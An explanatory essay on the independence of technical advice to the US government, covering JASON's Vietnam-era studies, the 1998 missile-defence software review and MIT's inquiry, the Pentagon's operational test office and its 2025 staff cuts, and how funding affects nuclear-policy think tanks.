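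The JASON scientists expected the North Vietnamese to adapt, for instance by clearing mines or deceiving the sensors, and said the United States would have to keep improving the system. They also warned that even a completely successful barrier might have no noticeable effect for some time. The warnings were candid, but described an open-ended contest rather than a quick way to end the bombing.

The Pentagon had part of the system working in Laos by late 1967, according to *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet by anti-war scientists at Berkeley. But the military used the barrier to supplement the bombing, not replace it, and American ground troops adopted the sensors to direct artillery.

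Some of the scientists helped to spread the technology. In 1970 the Pentagon planned to close the office that had developed it, but the office's director told Congress that members of the office's scientific committee had persuaded a senior official to reconsider. Brown and colleagues found three of the people he named on JASON's membership list. The military may have used the barrier in ways its designers had not intended, but some JASON members wanted the work to continue and expand.

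### The study of tactical nuclear weapons

Some JASON members also studied the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although no sponsor had asked them to. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group POGO, says they were alarmed by war games suggesting that such weapons might help the American side. One member heard a senior officer say it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright wrote the resulting study, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, which JASON issued in March 1967 and the government declassified in 2002.

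The four authors focused on the military consequences. They argued that the weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage even if it alone used them, because enemy troops were usually dispersed and hidden in forest. If the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with similar weapons, the United States would be worse off, since its own troops and supplies were concentrated in large bases and ports.

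A general who would dismiss a moral objection might have listened to this argument, but it depended on facts about one war. If the enemy had gathered in large formations and had no prospect of obtaining nuclear weapons, the same reasoning could have supported using them. Nobody has shown that the study affected a decision, so it is weak evidence that advice on purely military grounds restrained the government.

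### The protests and the members' defence

The public learned about the 1966 study in June 1971, when newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers. Until then, the only copies outside McNamara's office had gone to General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser. By January 1972, The Harvard Crimson was referring readers to a paperback edition for details.

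Protests followed that year. Young French scientists chased the physicist Murray Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France in Paris when he would not discuss his work for JASON. "I am not free to answer," he told them. In Trieste, 300 people denounced five JASON physicists as war criminals, including Eugene Wigner and Weinberg. Wigner replied that he was flattered. Weinberg's study opposing nuclear weapons was still secret, so his accusers could not take it into account.

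Brown and colleagues charged mainly that JASON had helped prolong the war by replacing American soldiers with machines, which reduced American casualties while the destruction in Indochina continued. Their other main charge was that JASON had let a small group of professors influence policy without the knowledge or consent of the public or its elected representatives. Few American physicists joined the protest. Almost all the participants at a summer school in Italy, about 60 people, signed a statement condemning scientists who worked on the war, but only 21 of more than 700 signed it at a physics meeting in the United States.

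JASON's members replied that they did civilian work too, on subjects such as air traffic control. Brown and colleagues answered that outsiders could not judge the balance between the two while the military projects stayed secret. A stronger defence, which members also gave Finkbeiner decades later, is that secret science needs critics with clearances, because small groups of government scientists cannot send classified work out for ordinary peer review and can lose touch with reality. The bombing study supports this defence, because the scientists told McNamara plainly that a major military programme was failing.

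Accepting the sponsor's terms probably made that study more effective. McNamara wanted the bombing to reduce infiltration, and the scientists showed that by this standard it was not working. He could have ignored a report that called the bombing immoral, as he could ignore other academic critics.

The same terms served the scientists badly when they designed the barrier. The published parts of their proposal list the mines, aircraft and money required, and describe one of the areas as virtually unpopulated, but do not estimate how many people the system would kill. Brown and colleagues point out that the sensors could not tell soldiers from civilians. The scientists could have reported that the bombing was failing and left others to design a replacement. The Pentagon Papers suggest that they felt some obligation to offer one, and McNamara might have found their criticism less useful without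 it. But an adviser who always offers a replacement will never tell the sponsor that something should not be done at all.

### The contract crises of 2002 and 2019

The first serious threat to JASON's contract was a dispute over who could join the group. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) provided nearly half of JASON's budget and held the contract through which other agencies paid for studies. DARPA told JASON to accept three new members, and JASON refused because they did not meet its standards. DARPA ended the relationship in March 2002. According to the Nautilus Institute, the contract was then 42 years old.

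Finkbeiner reports that after many phone calls and emails, the Defense Secretary's office asked the research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, to consider keeping JASON. That office gave JASON a new contract in June. JASON kept control of its membership only because another part of the Pentagon was willing to fund it.

In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract again. JASON was by then under the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose office had succeeded the one that rescued the group in 2002. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department justified the decision as a way to save money and might still buy individual studies. Those purchases would not have kept JASON together, since it also needed a managing contractor and somewhere to meet. International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors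 After Pentagon Ends Academics' Contract* quoted its vice chair, Ellen Williams, as saying there was "a very real chance" that it would disband.

This time the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, rescued JASON. It wanted three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium (Gaulkin, *A golden reprieve for JASON*, 2019). In June it gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract to manage them (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). Members of both parties in Congress had already written to the Pentagon to ask for a permanent solution.

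The 2002 crisis was a dispute over who could join JASON. The stated reason for the 2019 crisis was cost, though a department can use cost as an excuse to drop an inconvenient critic. Neither crisis is known to have been punishment for a particular finding. JASON survived both times because it had several customers, and one of them needed it enough to take over the contract.

By December 2020 the Defense Department was planning to invite competitive bids to manage JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. JASON was still working in 2024, when the National Science Foundation published JASON's report on research security. Its status in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. JASON does not publicise its membership and much of its work is secret, so a lack of news is weak evidence that it has closed.

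Edwards (2026), in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*, reports that the Pentagon has merged two of its own science advisory boards, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, into a single body of 18 experts from industry, government and research. The undersecretary for research and engineering, whose predecessor ended JASON's contract in 2019, set up the new board.

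## Weapons testing: the missile-defence dispute and the Pentagon's test office

JASON mostly advised on whether an idea could work. Weapons testers judge whether a product the Pentagon has paid for does what the company claims, and the officials who commission the tests usually hope for a favourable result. Weapons testing is the closest historical parallel to government testing of AI models. In 1998 a missile-defence office asked scientists from several FFRDCs to check a contractor's software, and the argument over their report lasted until 2007. Congress had tried to address the same problem in 1983 by creating a Pentagon test office that reports directly to lawmakers. The Defense Secretary cut most of that office's staff in 2025.

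### Telling a warhead from a decoy

In the 1990s several companies were developing a "kill vehicle", a small craft that would ram an incoming nuclear warhead above the atmosphere. An enemy missile can release decoys, such as balloons, along with the warhead. They all travel together in space because there is no air to slow the light decoys more than the heavy warhead. The kill vehicle's sensor detects a cluster of infrared sources, and the vehicle has to identify the warhead among them.

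Boeing's kill vehicle used software from a subcontractor, TRW, to distinguish the warhead from decoys. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes the method. The sensor measured the infrared radiation from each object over tens of seconds and converted it into a digital signal. The software extracted key features from each signal, compared them with predictions of how each type of object would look at that point in the flight, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The method therefore needed good advance knowledge of the enemy's decoys.

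Boeing tested the sensor in space on 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A). The targets were one mock warhead and nine decoys, according to *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), the report that eventually closed the dispute. The sensor only had to observe them, and nobody attempted an interception. Officials regarded the flight as an early experiment, but just before it they decided to use its data to test TRW's software on the ground.

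The sensor did not cool to the intended temperature, its power supply was noisy, and it produced false alarms at more than 200 times the rate Boeing's requirement allowed. In August 1997 Boeing and TRW nevertheless called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", and reported that the software had ranked the mock warhead first. In April 1998 they disclosed in writing that this result came from about a third of the signals. They had left out signals from most of the early part of the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and from some of the final seconds.

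Even an undisputed success would have been thin evidence. With ten objects, software that ranked them at random would put the warhead first one time in ten. If analysts could also choose which stretch of data to report, the odds of a lucky success would rise. With three independent stretches to choose from, they would be

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Neighbouring stretches of one flight are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Nobody has shown that TRW chose its data this way, but the possibility explains why so much of the later argument was about a few missing seconds.

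### Schwartz's lawsuit and the 1998 review

Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer, joined TRW in September 1995. She helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, an extended Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter could not extract the features it was supposed to, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her the next month.

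In April Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. TRW removed the filter from the software that October, saying the kill vehicle's computer could not run it. She later widened her lawsuit to allege that TRW had also misrepresented the main software and its performance on the IFT-1A data. No court ruled on whether her allegations were true.

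The Justice Department had to decide whether to take over the case, so it asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to look into it. Nichols Research Corporation, a contractor that already helped the Pentagon oversee Boeing's work, did the first technical review. Nichols ran the software through 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But the simulated decoys were simple, and Nichols gave the software perfect knowledge of what every object would look like. Nichols did not test the software on the flight data, citing limited resources. Its engineers told GAO that they could have done so within two weeks of getting all the information they needed.

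The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so he asked for an independent panel. The missile-defence programme office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an existing advisory group that drew its scientists from FFRDCs. Two of the five reviewers came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

The programme office thus commissioned the check on its own contractor and set the terms. Godfrey quotes the director of the Pentagon's missile-defence organisation as writing that the scope was "narrowly defined to provide confidence" to the programme's manager that the system would perform as required. That wording sounds more like a request for reassurance than an open inquiry.

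The team wrote its own version of the critical parts of the software but did not process the sensor's raw data. It used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, covering the same third of the flight, and built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. The results were essentially the same as TRW's, which was good evidence that TRW had reported its calculation accurately but not that the inputs were sound. A team member told GAO that using the contractors' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data.

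In January 1999 the team reported that the software was "well designed" and worked properly, though it needed some refinement. It also called the software fragile and warned that it could perform much worse if the reference data did not match what the enemy launched. In March the Justice Department decided not to join the lawsuit, relying mainly on the two technical reviews. An Army legal office had also advised against joining, but its officials later told GAO that they remembered very little about the case.

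### Postol's charges and GAO's findings

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and critic of missile defence, heard about Schwartz's claims and analysed the test himself. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House alleging that Boeing and TRW had misrepresented the results. He claimed the sensor's data contained nothing that could distinguish the warhead from the decoys, and that officials and contractors had tampered with data to hide this. He also accused the review team of picking a period when the warhead happened to look bright, and of claiming it could find an oscillation in signals that had none.

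By 2001 he was calling the review itself fraudulent. Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003) quotes him calling the affair potentially "the most serious fraud that we've seen at a great American university". But in 2002 he had told MIT's investigator that he was not accusing the two Lincoln authors of misconduct. He wanted the laboratory's managers to explain why they had not warned investigators about what he considered false conclusions.

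The review was secret, and Postol had only a late draft from which a Pentagon investigator had removed words, paragraphs, equations and labels on graphs. The FBI looked into his charges at the request of members of Congress and attributed some of the discrepancies he had found to these gaps. It concluded in 2001 that the dispute was scientific and that his allegation of criminal conduct had no basis.

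GAO's 2002 report did not fully support either side. It found that the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations in writing by April 1998, but had used undefined words such as "excellent" that could mislead readers. The disclosures had not circulated widely. A manager in the project office told GAO that his office had not passed on the problems it heard about in August 1997 because it was responsible for the contract.

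GAO also concluded that neither Nichols nor the review team had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. The auditors lacked the resources to repeat the analysis, so they could not vouch for the claim either.

The missing final seconds of data were not fully explained. The review team had said that TRW stopped using data when objects began to leave the sensor's field of view, but GAO found that the cut came several seconds earlier. Boeing said that the images had begun to blur, but GAO could not confirm this for all the excluded data. The contractors' April 1998 report did cover some of these seconds, during which one decoy rose in the software's ranking but the mock warhead stayed first.

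According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon and the contractors dismissed the report as irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. In 2005, a GAO investigator alleged that the agency had found evidence of misconduct and suppressed it. GAO's managers denied this.

GAO also asked how the programme office knew that the review team was independent. Officials there said they had relied on the rules for FFRDCs and on the centres' agreements with their sponsors. Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that they saw the team's members as "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the programme. They recommended panels that include both supporters and critics. The official who had requested the review replied that he wanted people who already understood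 the subject and could work quickly. His reason was fair, but the review took about eight months instead of the planned one or two, and a critic on the panel would probably have asked for the raw data.

### How secrecy blocked MIT's investigation

MIT manages Lincoln Laboratory, so its rules on research misconduct covered the two Lincoln authors. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) describes how the university tried to apply those rules. In March 2002 MIT appointed Edward Crawley, an aeronautics professor with a security clearance, to conduct a preliminary inquiry. His first draft found no evidence of misconduct and recommended going no further. He changed the recommendation after two detailed responses from Postol. His final report, in November, still did not find misconduct, but it listed six unresolved questions and called for a full investigation. MIT decided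 to use outside experts with clearances.

In January 2003 the government invoked the state secrets privilege in Schwartz's lawsuit against TRW and in a similar one she had brought against Raytheon. The privilege allows the government to withhold evidence from a court on national security grounds. The court dismissed both lawsuits in February. In May the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the organisation that had commissioned the review, refused to let MIT's investigators see the classified documents. The investigators had to show a "need to know" as well as hold a clearance, and the agency decided that their work was not essential to a classified programme.

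The agency said no investigation was necessary because GAO and the FBI had already found no fraud or misconduct. MIT answered that neither had addressed the six questions, and GAO had expressly declined to vouch for the review's accuracy. The agency then told MIT that Crawley's report contained secrets too, and ordered the university to collect all copies and move them to a secure location.

Some of this secrecy was surely justified, because an enemy who knew how the sensor separated warheads from decoys could design better decoys. Godfrey later agreed that the investigation could not have been done without classified material. But the risk of helping an enemy is a much weaker reason to keep the documents from investigators with clearances than from the public. The agency that denied access also had an interest in what the investigation found.

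The impasse lasted 33 months, and Canizares and colleagues attribute most of the delay to it. In February 2006 the Pentagon started its own investigation, led by Brendan Godfrey, the director of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. At MIT's insistence, the Pentagon also appointed an outside adviser, Norman Augustine, a retired industry executive and former Pentagon official. Godfrey's employer, the Air Force, sponsored Lincoln Laboratory, and Augustine disclosed past involvement with several of the organisations concerned. But the two men got access to everything they asked for, and they interviewed nearly 50 people.

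| Complaint about the 1998 review | Godfrey's finding in January 2007 |
| --- | --- |
| It did not mention the sensor's faults | Correct. The faults were so important that the team should have discussed them |
| It covered only 17 seconds of data | The team could have used about 7 more. The software still chose the mock warhead in them, though one decoy's probability rose sharply near the end |
| It wrongly explained a sudden change in the software's rankings | Incorrect. The change came from a new feature becoming available, as the team had reported |
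| It claimed to find an oscillation that did not exist | Incorrect. The data did contain a dominant frequency |
| Its overall praise for the software did not fit the weaknesses it listed | The wording was "generous", but the team stated the weaknesses clearly straight afterwards |

Godfrey accepted the authors' defence that the report was meant for only about ten people, and that those involved in the test already knew about the sensor's faults. This defence is less convincing when applied to the Justice Department's lawyers, who were among the intended readers but had not been involved in the test.

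He found no research misconduct and recommended that the Pentagon make reasonable efforts to exonerate the two Lincoln authors publicly. Federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It excludes honest error. His finding therefore cleared the pair of dishonesty, but did not establish that their review was thorough enough. He also found that official and contractor claims about what IFT-1A had demonstrated "seem overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them. He blamed the Pentagon for excessive delay, during which memories faded and a key participant died. The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the university considered the matter closed.

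The accusation of fraud against the reviewers failed, and Postol was wrong about at least one important technical point. But the critics were right that the review was narrow and that officials had overstated what the test had shown. The programme office's influence is clearest in the question it set the reviewers, which was whether TRW's conclusions followed from TRW's own processed data. The more important question was whether the sensor and software could tell a warhead from a decoy.

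### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), this was out of concern that the military services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. In an operational test, military personnel use a weapon in realistic conditions to find out whether it would help them in combat. A weapon can meet its technical specifications and still fail such a test.

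The president nominates the test office's director, and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, the president must choose based on fitness for the job, without regard to party, and must give Congress the reasons for dismissing a director. The director reports directly to the Defense Secretary, without needing approval from the officials who buy weapons.

The services carry out the tests themselves, but they cannot begin testing a major programme until the director has approved the test plan. The director can send observers and has a legal right to the department's test records and data. Before a major weapon moves from limited to full production, the director must report to the Secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress also gets an annual report, and if it is classified, the director must provide an unclassified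 version.

The table below compares these arrangements with the 1998 review.

| | The 1998 software review | The test office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the subject? | The missile-defence programme office | Congress for major programmes; the director or the Secretary can add others |
| Who could publish? | Only the government, which kept the review secret | The director, who reports to Congress and must provide an unclassified annual report |
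| Who outside could check the work? | GAO, after long waits for documents, and investigators whom the Pentagon admitted | GAO and congressional committees; the public can read conclusions but often not the data |
| What happened to unwelcome findings? | The team reported weaknesses in the software but left out the sensor's faults | Congress receives them, but the department can still buy the weapon |

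The director cannot veto a weapon, so the Pentagon could plan to field its missile-defence system before carrying out all of the office's testing recommendations. The office made 50 of these in August 2000, including more launch sites and interception areas to make the tests less artificial. GAO's *Missile Defense*, an unclassified update of a June 2003 report, found that the Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the flight-test recommendations but would not finish many of them before September 2004, when it planned to begin fielding the system. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* warned that a memorandum from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restructuring the programme threatened the office's independence over missile defence.

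The law also restricts help from industry. The office generally cannot hire advisers who took part in developing, producing or testing the weapon they would assess. The director can waive this rule, but must state in writing that there are sufficient safeguards for impartiality. Much of the office's analytic support comes instead from the FFRDC that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs.

An FFRDC sells no weapons, but its leaders can still have conflicts of interest. In 2006 the institute's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also a director of EDO Corporation, which supplied equipment for the F-22 fighter. A study by the institute had just supported a proposal to buy F-22s under a multi-year contract. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Blair had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules by not withdrawing from work on the F-22, but found no evidence that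 he had influenced the study's result.

Blair's two positions and his failure to step aside were enough to prove that he broke the conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules are useful because an institute can enforce them without proving that the conflict influenced a study. For the same reason, a breach does not prove that the study was wrong.

### The staff cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by area, but its May 2025 figures add up to a lower total.

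| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth's memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He argued that these made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly, and estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year. In November he gave a broader justification for his changes to weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument,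 since soldiers can also die because a useful weapon arrives late. But shortening a test saves lives only if the weapon works, and that is harder to determine with fewer testers.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office. Quade knew the work, but he came from one of the services whose weapons the office assesses.

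Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and feared that a skeleton staff could not oversee major programmes. In October two other Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, told Hegseth that weakening the office was "dangerous" and put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The claimed annual saving is about 0.4 percent of that sum. Former senior defence officials made a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

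GAO's June 2026 audit supports much of the criticism. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, after four years in which the number never fell below 237. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Even with fewer programmes, the workload per civilian post grew from about three programmes before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026, based on GAO's breakdown of posts.

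The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had taken on more programmes, often in fields they did not know well. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Gaps had appeared in electronic warfare, for example. Staff also lost some access to test data for about two months, because the cuts stopped work on a support contract and the office relied on a data repository that the Institute for Defense Analyses managed.

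The Pentagon's faster "middle tier" route for buying weapons had already left another gap in oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office was overseeing only 15 of the route's roughly 110 programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, and the office's staff worried that the military services could use it to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

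The effect on the office's reports is harder to measure. Congress directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. GAO identified a greater risk of missed defects, but it did not identify a confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Such a case could take years to appear, and an office with fewer experts is less likely to find it.

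Hegseth weakened the office by removing most of the people who did its work, without having to censor a report or dismiss a confirmed director. The law protects the director's access to data and right to report, but it did not prevent the staff cuts. The cuts also abolished the senior executive rank of the director's deputies, which had given them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the military services. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing, whether the law should require it to oversee middle-tier programmes, and whether the Pentagon should have its own repository for test data.

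## Nuclear weapons think tanks and their funders

Unlike the Pentagon's test office, which lost most of its staff on one official's order, think tanks that write about nuclear weapons are mostly outside the government and can usually publish without an agency's permission. But they depend on grants and donations, and many of their donors build nuclear weapons or are part of governments that rely on them. The most direct evidence of how this money affects their work comes from interviews with donors and recipients.

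### The study of 45 think tanks

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris studied these ties in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They set out to test a hypothesis by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutes supporting the existing nuclear order get money and political backing while those that challenge it do not.

In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding sources of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. They counted funders as having a stake in nuclear weapons if they were companies with nuclear weapons contracts or governments that explicitly base their security on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. All 45 think tanks acknowledged money from at least one of these two kinds of funder. Donors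 who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison.

The figure of 45 out of 45 depends on a broad definition, because many Western governments rely on nuclear deterrence, including some without nuclear weapons. Fewer institutes took money from companies. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) cites what appears to be the same study, though it gives the sample as 40. According to that brief, 58 percent of the institutes received money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons systems, including eight of the top ten. Some institutes received only a small part of their budget from funders with a stake, and most did not disclose exact amounts.

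According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff, as well as grant managers, who handle the money for the funders.

The interviewees said outright censorship was rare, but one analyst said a whole project ended after a major funder intervened. *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*, an article in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, describes two more cases from the study. In one, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons abruptly withdrew its funding and bankrupted an institute that had published critical work on deterrence. A former employee was sure the withdrawal was political. In the other, pressure from a funder steered a report away from criticism, and the analysts were told to write about terrorists instead of "government militarism".

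Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and all considered it a serious problem for the field. They softened arguments or avoided topics to keep current funders and attract new ones, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would drive funders away. One grant manager confirmed that recipients know they may not get another grant if they are "very disloyal".

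Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the most influence through their choice of whom to support, which they call "perspective filtering". Suppose ten analysts favour a larger nuclear arsenal and ten favour a smaller one. If grants allow the first group to hire ten people who share their view, the public will hear from twice as many analysts who favour a larger arsenal as analysts who favour a smaller one, even though all of them are sincere.

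Some funders want to learn from the research. Others told the researchers they wanted contacts, influence over public debate, or the reputation that comes from working with respected experts. A grant manager at a company involved in producing nuclear weapons systems said he was not very interested in the research. He hoped recipients would hesitate to say anything that might harm the company.

### What the interviews can show

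The interviews are good evidence that funders apply pressure and that analysts respond to it. The grant managers' remarks are particularly valuable because funders have little to gain from admitting that they hope to discourage criticism.

Pelopidas's interviews are better evidence that funders influence analysts than of how often it happens. Analysts with a grievance have more reason to talk about their funders than contented ones do. Pelopidas got candid answers by promising not to name anyone, so outsiders can't check the stories. An analyst may also drop an argument because they wrongly expect a funder to object.

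The study also can't show how any particular publication would have read without the money. All 45 institutes took some of it, so there was no unfunded group to compare them with. Earlier drafts would help, and they occasionally become public. According to Quincy, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, once received over $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the center drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, an ally of the Emirates. It dropped that call after an email exchange with its own national security experts. This made the statement softer, but those experts may have thought the softer version was better policy.

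In the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas also argued that the leading institutes mostly recommend small adjustments to nuclear policy, even though the United States and Russia drastically cut their arsenals after the mid-1980s. Funding may be part of the reason, but an institute that wants to influence officials also has reason to propose only what they might accept.

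The two researchers seem to have taken two positions on how far to distrust these institutes. In their essay about the study, they say they value the work of many of the think tanks and worry mainly about the field as a whole. But in a passage of the study that Responsible Statecraft quotes, they advise readers to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. The evidence supports the essay's position much better, because we can't tell from a survey of donors and a set of anonymous interviews which institutes' research is unreliable.

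### RAND's place in the funding totals

In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, launched a public database of think tank funding, compiled from the donor lists of 50 leading American think tanks for 2019 to 2023. It records at least $1.49 billion from the US government, more than $110 million from foreign governments and more than $34.7 million from Pentagon contractors. The true figures are probably higher, because many institutes report donations only in ranges and Quincy used the bottom of each range.

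More than $1.4 billion of the government money went to the RAND Corporation. That leaves less than about $90 million over five years for the other 49 institutes, which is less than they received from foreign governments. The US government was by far the largest of these three sources in total mainly because of its funding for RAND, so the total does not show how think tanks in general were funded.

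A RAND contract is also a different kind of relationship from a grant.

| | RAND's defence research centres | Grant-funded think tanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the subject? | Mostly the Pentagon, which requests nearly all the projects at its study centres | Usually the institute, from subjects that someone will fund |
| Who could publish? | The sponsor controls the release of classified studies; RAND publishes much of the rest | The institute, though some funders comment on drafts |
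| Who outside could check the work? | For classified studies, only people with clearances | Anyone can check a published argument, but rarely the institute's dealings with funders |
| What happened to unwelcome findings? | In the cases from the 1950s and 1960s, officials accepted some and ignored others, and RAND kept its contracts | Institutes published some, but analysts described a cancelled project, a softened report and many self-censored arguments |

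The Pentagon therefore has much more say over what RAND studies than a donor has over what a typical think tank studies. But RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, and those companies are the donors that worry critics of other institutes. A dollar total doesn't show either difference. Each funder's share of an institute's budget would be a better measure of dependence, but most institutes don't publish enough information to calculate it.

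Some money is hard to classify even when its source is known. The Intercept (2021) reported that Alion Science, a company with a $769 million Pentagon intelligence contract, had passed some of the money to its subcontractor, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Quincy's database uses think tanks' own disclosures and excludes journalists' findings, so it will miss such payments unless the think tank lists them.

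### Funding and opinions on Ukraine and Iran

In a 2023 brief, Quincy tried to connect think tanks' funding with what they tell the public about the war in Ukraine. It identified donors for 27 of 33 top-ranked American foreign policy institutes, and 21 of the 27 had money from the Pentagon or its contractors. Quincy then searched the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from March 2022 to January 2023 for articles about US military involvement in the war, and found 1,247 mentions of the 33 institutes. Institutes with defence money accounted for 85 percent of the mentions, those without it for 12 percent, and those with undisclosed donors for the rest.

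Quincy emphasised that the newspapers cited institutes funded by defence contractors more than seven times as often as institutes that were not. But the first group also had three and a half times as many institutes. It included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which got less than 1 percent of its money from defence contractors. Moving Carnegie to the second group narrows the gap in citations considerably.

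| | With defence money | Without defence money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutes | 21 | 6 |
| Mentions | 1,064 | 147 |
| Mentions per institute | 51 | 25 |
| Mentions per institute if Carnegie changes groups | 48 | 37 |

The gap between the two groups would be wider without Human Rights Watch, which accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions in the second group. The other five institutes averaged fewer than six each. Newspaper readers mostly heard from institutes with some defence money, but the comparison gives little evidence about whether the money got those institutes into the newspapers.

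Quincy also read the ten most recent publications on the war in Ukraine from each of the leading institutes, up to the invasion's first anniversary in February 2023, and the last ten press mentions of the five most-cited ones. Institutes with substantial defence funding often argued for sending more weapons, and some rejected a compromise with Russia. Carnegie wrote mainly about Russian politics, and Human Rights Watch documented war crimes. Quincy called this a correlation and said it had not tried to establish causation. That caution was right, partly because Human Rights Watch would presumably document war crimes whoever funded it.

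Institutes that change funders would provide a better test. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was among the top recipients of defence industry money from 2014 to 2018. In 2023 it told Quincy that it had decided to refuse such money, and its president has said he is ready to confront "well-connected defense contractors". His stance may be a result of giving up the money, or Heritage may have given it up because its views had already changed. Researchers could compare its publications from before and after the decision, ideally using readers who did not know which period each came from.

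Grouping institutes by political outlook would not show how their funders affect their research. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) sorts more than a hundred think tanks by ideology. It puts CSIS, which takes donations from weapons companies, in the same category as RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which run research centres for the Pentagon.

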